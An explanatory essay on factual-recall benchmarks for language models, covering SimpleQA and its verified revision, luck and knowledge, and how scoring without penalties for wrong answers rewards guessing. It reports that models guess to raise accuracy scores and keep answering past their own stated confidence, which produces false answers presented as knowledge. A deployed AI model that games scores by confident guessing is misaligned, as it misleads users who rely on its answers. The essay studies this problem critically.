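By 2024, the best models scored too well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those tests to distinguish between them, so Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built a harder test, SimpleQA. Question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, and if all four were right, they had to write a different question. The answers usually came from versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the team replaced one model with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some slightly easier questions. Writers also had to link to a web page that supported the answer, and the team kept only questions with sources from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

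SimpleQA accuracy is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because the trainers threw out the questions that GPT-4 found easy. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of all facts wrong. Wei and colleagues checked whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models and found that Anthropic's Claude models also scored below 50%, which suggests that the questions were hard for language models in general.

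The grade "not attempted" gives models some credit for restraint, but the grading ignores any doubt a model expresses alongside an answer. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model gets "not attempted" if it says it doesn't know, but "incorrect" if it names Virgil van Dijk, even if it adds that it is not sure. Expressing doubt doesn't change the grade of a right answer either.

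To rank models, Wei and colleagues combine accuracy and precision into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. If a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong, and does not attempt *n*, then

*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

We can use this formula to work out when guessing helps. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator, because attempted questions count twice, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. If *q* is the chance of being right, the guess adds 2*q* to the numerator on average, so it raises the expected score whenever *q* is greater than *F*/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it had more than about a 19% chance of being right, whereas Watson usually needed 50%.

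Wei and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, that guessing always improves a model's expected score when it is at least 50% sure of the answer. They suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, but did not use this for their main results because the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard, and its faults mattered more as developers competed on it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000.

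Much of the original set was repetitive. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and several about the season and episode in which something happened in *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the writers' incentives caused this, because a writer who had found one kind of question that GPT-4 got wrong could easily produce more. The team allowed only one question per source page and then removed close matches, which left 2,664 questions. They removed another 809 because the websites supporting the answers had restricted AI companies' use of their content. Finally, they balanced the topics and types of answer. Dates made up a third of the answers in SimpleQA and make up 22% in the new set, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page.

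The team then checked the remaining 1,218 questions for ambiguity and conflicting sources, corrected some answers, and removed 145 questions, or 12%. OpenAI had estimated that only about 3% of its questions had problems. The two figures are not directly comparable because Google's team had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. That selection probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

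The team also relaxed the marking of numbers. Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018, and the original grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new answer key accepts answers within about 5% for large numbers like this one and about 1% for medium-sized ones, but requires the exact figure for small counts. This change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

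These corrections made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues removed 73 more questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve. Gemini's score fell back to 55.6%. The percentage depends heavily on how hard the designers chose to make the test. It can show which of two models recalls more of these facts, but it does not measure the share of all facts that a model knows.

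The results also show how little the F-score rewards abstention. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh.

| Model | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 54.1% | 28.3% |

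The three models had almost the same precision, so an answer from any of them was about equally likely to be right. Claude gave far fewer right answers, which is a disadvantage, but it also gave fewer than half as many wrong ones. Someone who looks only at the F-scores would conclude that Claude was about half as good.

Haas and colleagues limit their benchmark to what a model can recall without help. When they let models use tools such as web search, the results were nearly perfect. Users can therefore learn little from a closed-book score about how often a chatbot with web access will get such facts right. They also keep SimpleQA's restriction to short answers, which Wei and colleagues had called its main limitation.

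Google has since tried to bring the questions closer to what people want to know. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book set based on questions that reflect the interests of many users. But it kept only questions that models found difficult and whose answers Wikipedia supported. So although the topics may be more relevant, the score still can't be read as an error rate for everyday questions.

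### How developers report the scores now

Scores on SimpleQA Verified rose quickly after its release. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and presented the gain as an improvement in factuality. The newer model did recall many more of the facts, but the accuracy figure does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Several generations of models have come out since then, so the best models today can probably score well above 72.1%.

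Model reports in 2026 often fold factual questions into a broader score. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that the model scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from 42 for its predecessor. The index combines ten benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The report attributes the gain to improvements in agent performance and "knowledge/hallucination". Including a test with penalties gives developers a reason to reduce wrong answers, but the total does not show how much of the gain came from knowing more facts, from abstaining more often or from unrelated skills.

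*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters developed from the openly available Qwen3.5. A long table in the paper lists "Factuality" alongside coding, mathematics and legal work. The model averaged 78.5% over all the benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3.5, but scored lower on factuality, with 73.7% compared with 76.2%.

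## Does a correct answer show that the system knows the fact?

Developers report accuracy on factual questions as a measure of what a model knows, but a right answer can also come from luck. A contestant who tosses a coin to choose between Almaty and Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan, and says "Astana", earns the point without knowing the answer. Philosophers widely share this judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several, including Marshall Swain, who wrote that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge".

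A person can have good evidence for a true belief and still be right by luck. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a woman looks at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a good reason to believe it is noon, but she doesn't know it, because a glance a few minutes later would have misled her.

Some philosophers explain such cases with a "safety" condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Timothy Williamson's version, that someone who knows something "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Williamson allows no errors in similar cases, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few, as long as none occur in the most similar ones.

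Failing to form a belief does not count as an error under the safety condition. A woman who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. Likewise, a system that sometimes abstains can still be safe when it does answer. Pritchard also extends the condition to false beliefs about other things that the same method would have produced. He needs this for mathematical truths, which could not have been false, but it suits quiz facts too. Astana will still be the capital of Kazakhstan if we ask again tomorrow, but the same method might then produce "Almaty".

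The condition is not a precise test. Williamson himself thinks we cannot decide which cases are similar without already having some idea of who knows what, and other philosophers have described people who seem to know things they could easily have got wrong. Whether language models have beliefs is a separate question. We can still change a question slightly and see whether a system that answered the original correctly gets the new version wrong. Researchers have tried asking new questions, choosing less famous subjects, changing the wording and repeating the same question.

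### Questions the system has seen before

Around 2020, developers usually trained question-answering systems on thousands of sample questions, then tested them on other questions from the same collection. No test question appeared word for word in the training set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked whether the test questions were new in more than their wording.

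In TriviaQA, 72% of the test answers also appeared in the training set, and in Natural Questions 64% did, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. To find repeated questions, three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each collection with training questions that had similar answers, up to 50 for each test question. About a third of the test questions had a match. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" was in the training set. In a sample of 100 matched pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

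The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each of four systems answered correctly. The 11-billion-parameter model comes from the 2020 paper that introduced closed-book testing.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Closed-book model, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
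| BART, a smaller closed-book model | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup program returned the answer to the most similar question in the training set. Its overall score matched BART's, though it could answer almost no new questions. Like Russell's clock, it was right only when the answer it gave happened to fit the question. If a test question asked who directed a film and the closest training question asked who starred in it, the program would return the actor.

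The largest closed-book model knew some things beyond its training questions, since it correctly answered 9.4% of the questions with no overlap, while the lookup program answered none. That figure may understate the model's knowledge. Lewis and colleagues expected fewer of these questions to have common answers, such as countries and public figures, so they were probably harder as well as new.

Today's models learn from collections of web text that may include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. On a mathematics test, it lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. A factual test is supposed to measure recall, so a model that has read a question with its answer may still have learned the fact. But the questions cover only a sample of facts, and if a model has already seen them, its score no longer shows how well it recalls the many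 facts that nobody has turned into test questions.

Keeping questions private reduces the risk of contamination. On AA-Omniscience, scores on the public questions closely match those on the private ones, so contamination probably does not explain the results. But when a developer runs its own private test, outsiders have to trust the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to address this problem.

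### Famous and obscure facts

A model may do well even on questions it has never seen, simply because they concern famous people and places. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, and used Wikipedia page views to measure fame. One question asks for George Rankin's occupation (politician). A response counted as correct if a right answer appeared anywhere in it, but the models tested in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) still answered only about 11% to 27% of the questions correctly.

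PopQA and similar studies showed that language models did poorly on rare facts, and researchers usually concluded that the models lacked the capacity to store them. Calderon and Yona tested this explanation on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage, two asking for the fact directly and two in reverse.

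This requirement resembles the safety condition in that one right answer is not enough, but it is much more lenient. The model answered each question eight times and had to be right more than half the time, so it could be counted as knowing a fact that it got wrong in three of the eight attempts.

The team tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The model had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without first reasoning at length, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Popularity therefore affected recall much more than storage. When the model reasoned before answering, recall improved by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for rare ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so these results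 may not extend to more obscure facts.

Newer models do better on obscure facts, at least when one answer is enough. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on little-known facts with more than one documented account. The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one verified answer, but they often left out the others. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account 5% of the time on average, while the best open-weight model with more than a trillion did so 52% of the time. A question that asks for one answer would not reveal these omissions, because a single account would earn full marks.

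### The same fact in other words

A person who knows when a war ended can usually answer correctly however the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models could do the same. They had an OpenAI model reword questions from SimpleQA and three other benchmarks, and discarded versions that shared too many words with the original. Two automatic checks then removed versions whose meaning had changed. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so that any change in an answer would come from the rewording.

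The average scores barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, and its accuracy was 38.4% when each question was scored by the most common grade across all its versions. But the most common grade differed from the original one on 14% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others, and the model received at least two different grades on 30%.

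Not all of these changes are signs of unsafe answers, because the grades include "not attempted". A small Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters received more than one grade on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1% correctly. Most of its changes were therefore presumably between a wrong answer and no answer, which would mean it was inconsistent about when to abstain.

A more useful figure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. Faghih and colleagues found that this was consistently lower than ordinary accuracy. The gap was widest for models of middling ability and smaller, but still visible, for the strongest. So some right answers on a normal benchmark depend on how its author happened to phrase the question. (A model that abstains on one version also fails this test, which makes it stricter than the safety condition.)

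Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording. In some cases, this score was 30 percentage points higher than ordinary accuracy, which they took as a sign that models have knowledge they cannot reliably retrieve. That may explain some of the gap, but lucky guesses can also produce one. If a model guesses separately on each of five versions of a question, with a 30% chance of being right each time, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being right at least once but only a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of being right all five times.

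One of their own experiments gives some reason for caution. They had models reword a SimpleQA question several times before answering it, to try to bring out hidden knowledge. GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one, which looks more like increased guessing than better recall.

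Calderon and Yona compared overall performance under two styles of phrasing and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. This can be reconciled with the results of Faghih and colleagues, who also found that averages hardly changed. Calderon and Yona also took eight answers to each question, whereas Faghih and colleagues took one answer to each version. If a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, a small difference in wording can alter a single response, while the success rate over eight attempts may change very little.

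Reversing a question has a clearer effect. A model may correctly say that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In Calderon and Yona's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two.

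The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the models could choose from several options. The models could recognise an answer that they could not produce, so they had not simply failed to learn the connection in both directions. Whether the failure counts against their knowledge of the original fact depends on whether the reverse question is a "similar case", and the safety condition does not settle that. People also find some things easier to recall in one direction. But for someone who relies on the system, a right answer to the direct question is not good evidence that it will answer the reverse one correctly.

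Faghih and colleagues reworded only English questions, so their results don't show whether a model that answers correctly in English would also answer correctly in another language.

### The same question again

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests repetition and small variations together. It put 544 simple prompts to 18 models, in 136 families that each contain an original and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming.

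The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The main score is stricter, because a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models attempted each prompt six times, so the published rate is presumably an average over the possible sets of four. The top five passed 85.8% of families on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. The top five passed every family when a model needed to succeed only once in several attempts, so they could do all of these tasks, but not every time.

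Some drop in the score is inevitable when a test requires several right answers in a row. If a model has a probability *p* of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of *k* right answers in a row is *p*ᵏ. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so the formula gives 0.978⁴, or 91%, for four attempts and 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, for sixteen. Its actual score for sixteen attempts was much higher, at 92.4%.

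The formula fails because errors cluster. A model that is always right on 90% of families and has a 70% chance of being right on each attempt in the other 10% has an overall accuracy of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 97%. The formula gives a pass rate of 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, but the model passes about 90% of families, because it never fails the easy ones and almost always makes at least one mistake in the hard ones. In general, the pass rate is the average of *p*ᵏ over all families, which is never lower than the average *p* raised to the power *k*.

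We can use the same reasoning to estimate how many of GPT-6.2 Astra's right answers were unsafe. It made at least one error in 7.6% of families, and 2.2% of all its answers were wrong, so it was wrong about 29% of the time within those families (2.2 ÷ 7.6). The other 71% of its answers there were right but could easily have been wrong. They make up 5.4% of all its answers, or about one in 18 of its right ones. The rest of its right answers came from families in which it was right all 16 times, which is good evidence that they were safe, though a seventeenth attempt could still have failed.

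Whether errors cluster also matters for long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warned that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors are independent and each step has a 97% chance of success, the model will fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. If errors cluster, the length of the task matters less than its content. A model could complete a hundred steps of a kind it always gets right, but often fail a three-step task if one step needs a skill it lacks.

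These results are only weak direct evidence about trivia. The prompts test skills such as counting, following instructions and reading pictures, and 316 of the 544 include an image. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs may still recall a date correctly every time. The British charity Full Fact has run daily repeat tests with factual questions closer to the ones people ask.

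As with SimpleQA, the way Kelly and colleagues selected prompts also makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of easy questions. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they chose tasks on which a failure would look absurd.

People also got some of the prompts wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the best models. If errors were independent, a rater with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors presumably cluster too, so the real figure would be higher, but few people would meet this standard on every family.

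## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

A system that is unsure of an answer can give its best guess or say that it doesn't know. Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero points, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and takes away a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

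*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is positive. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, as on *Jeopardy!*, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points, that threshold rises to 75%, and at nine times as many it rises to 90%. Scoring by accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is worthwhile at any chance above zero.

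Suppose a system can answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test without guessing, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Guessing on all 40 would add, on average, four right answers and 36 wrong ones.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Score if it guesses (64 right, 36 wrong) | Score if it abstains (60 right, 0 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
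| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |

Guessing raises the system's accuracy by four points, but the system has learned the same 60 facts either way, and more than a third of its answers are now false. Even a small penalty for wrong answers would make guessing the worse strategy. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the guesses add 4 − 36*L* points, which is negative once *L* is above 1/9.

### Negative marking and Chow's rule

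Examiners have the same problem with students. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, a student who knows nothing can expect to get a fifth of the questions right by guessing. If examiners take off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, guessing earns nothing on average, because 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists several examinations that have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

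With a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises a student's expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A student who can rule out one of the five options has a 25% chance and should still guess. The penalty removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but it would have to be several times larger to make students wait until they are fairly sure.

Engineers have a general version of the rule for machines that sort things into classes and can reject an uncertain case. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a right answer earns *R*, a wrong one *W* and an abstention *A*, the machine should answer when its chance of being right is above

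(*A* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

With 1 point for a right answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the formula gives *L*/(1 + *L*) again. A test can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. Giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 75%, the same as a three-point penalty. Ravikumar notes that any two schemes with the same threshold rank a set of systems in the same order.

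### Why language models have so much to guess about

The marking scheme would make little difference if models were rarely unsure. But Kalai and colleagues argue that uncertainty about rare facts is unavoidable. The group, three from OpenAI and one from the Georgia Institute of Technology, posted their paper in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. The model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. But it has read many sentences that give birthdays, and it has learned that they usually contain a date. If its predictions match the text it learned from, it will often produce a date, and for each person 364 of the 365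 possible dates are wrong.

The paper uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how common such gaps are. If you draw items at random from a large collection, the share of draws that produced something you saw only once is a good estimate of the chance that your next draw will be something new. So if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear in it at all.

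The researchers prove a version of this for a simplified world in which every question has one randomly chosen answer. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if *s* is 20%, a model that matches its training text closely will be wrong at least 19% of the time.

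The bound does not mean a chatbot has to hallucinate. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very poorly, so *δ* would be large. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. After pretraining, developers can train models to do this.

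The argument about rare facts also leaves some errors unexplained. Books and articles usually appear in many lists and web pages, yet models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, suggests that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. The theory simplifies truth, too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework behind the argument, a "fact" is any statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers separate valid statements from errors, but they assume that the training text contains no errors. The researchers expect models trained on realistic text to make more mistakes.

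### How benchmarks mark "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most benchmarks reward it. In mid-2025, they examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine marked each response as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an otherwise fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, science, coding or instruction-following, and none is a trivia set like SimpleQA, so the problem extends well beyond quiz questions.

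SimpleQA does record abstentions, but developers often quote only the accuracy. The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy. It got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that the older model had led only because it guessed more.

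As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the marking scheme in the question, as examiners do for students. A designer might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. The researchers call this an "open rubric" in their *Nature* paper. They would add it to benchmarks that developers already care about, since separate hallucination tests have attracted less attention.

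A February 2026 experiment tested the idea with a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives points per 100 questions without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, marking not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, marking stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
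| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the questions did not state the marking scheme, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18.

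The gains in the fourth column need careful reading because they come from a different procedure. The researchers told models never to abstain, so they had each model pick the better of its two answers. Accuracy still gave no reward for abstention. The column shows that a model can guess when the scoring favours guessing and abstain when it doesn't, so developers need not give up accuracy to reduce hallucination.

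Other experiments found that models often ignore a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models that they would lose up to 25 points for a wrong answer to a medical question, which implies a confidence threshold of 96%. The models kept answering much as before, and their error rates, which ranged from 6% to 36%, hardly changed. On harder science questions, several models abstained more as the penalty rose, but GPT-4o declined only 21% of the questions even when the penalty was 100 points.

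*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' decisions to answer or decline with the confidence they reported. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models kept answering questions that they should have declined given their stated confidence. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold rule to those confidence figures, so the figures contained useful information that the models weren't using. An open rubric can measure this failure but can't correct it without further training.

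### SimpleQA's first results, marked again

In September 2026, Ravikumar rescored the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, subtracting one or two points for each wrong answer. The table lists the models in order of accuracy, with their new ranks in brackets.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
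| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
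| A system that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth of the eight with a penalty of 1. It fell behind Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that attempted only a quarter of the questions and got 5% right. With a penalty of 2, the two models that abstained most took the top two places.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than half of the questions it attempts. The best precision here was o1-preview's 47%, so every model would have scored below a system that never answered. The scores would have been low partly because SimpleQA is deliberately hard. The models also were not told that wrong answers would lose points, and some might have abstained more if they had been.

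Developers have since replaced all eight models, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 43 on the same questions with the same penalty, without being warned about it. The table still clearly shows how much a ranking can depend on the marking scheme, but it does not describe the systems people use today.

### Do benchmarks really shape the models?

Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is plausible because companies report the scores prominently. But the two papers show only that a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would favour guessing, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this pressure.

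The evidence about training is better. Ravikumar cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which models trained to reason were, on average, 24% worse at abstaining than similar models without that training. He attributes such effects to training that rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for declining to answer. The study compared only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also concerns training rewards, which can discourage abstention whether or not a public leaderboard does.

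Ravikumar also considers the main counterevidence, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used honesty training to make their models better at abstaining, while the major benchmarks stayed the same. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though its caution gave it lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini. Ravikumar still thinks benchmark reform is necessary to close the gap completely, but says he would withdraw that claim if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of abstention. The progress so far suggests that accuracy benchmarks discourage developers from training models to abstain but don't prevent it.

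Commercial pressure may matter as much as scoring. Xing, a university researcher, argued in response to the OpenAI paper that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computation to work out whether it is sure enough to answer. If so, a company might keep a model that guesses even if every leaderboard penalised it.

Developers can also put the penalty directly into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate models with different penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches a model one fixed threshold, so a user for whom mistakes do more harm generally needs a retrained model or a different one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives the model a required threshold with each question, but notes that the scoring rule provides an incentive and does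 not ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. A model that estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 40% will answer under a 75% threshold and lose points on average.

### Who sets the penalty?

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false figure for how much weight a lift can carry. No single penalty suits both, and the choice of penalty can change which model scores higher. In Ravikumar's table, o1-preview outscores Claude 3 Sonnet only if the penalty is below about 1.3.

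Leaving out the penalty for wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues did in their main SimpleQA results, amounts to choosing a penalty of zero. Few people who ask a factual question would agree that a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose a penalty of 1. They told models to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that isn't given the penalty can set its confidence threshold for answering too high or too low, and so lose points for a reason unrelated to its knowledge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o, which had been given no threshold, was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. That threshold would be too cautious for a test with a penalty of 1 and too bold for one with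 a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues think that stating the penalty in advance largely solves this problem, because even an arbitrary penalty is then fair and one model can do best at every threshold. Ravikumar proposes publishing each model's score over a range of penalties, so that readers can find the score for the penalty that fits their use. Neither proposal settles how a chatbot should handle an ordinary question. The *Nature* paper concedes that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, which makes tests without a stated threshold more realistic.

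### When silence wins

A system that never answers can score well when wrong answers are penalized, even though it is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have ranked fourth against the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. But they argue that real models don't behave this way, and that even the most reluctant one attempted 42% of the questions.

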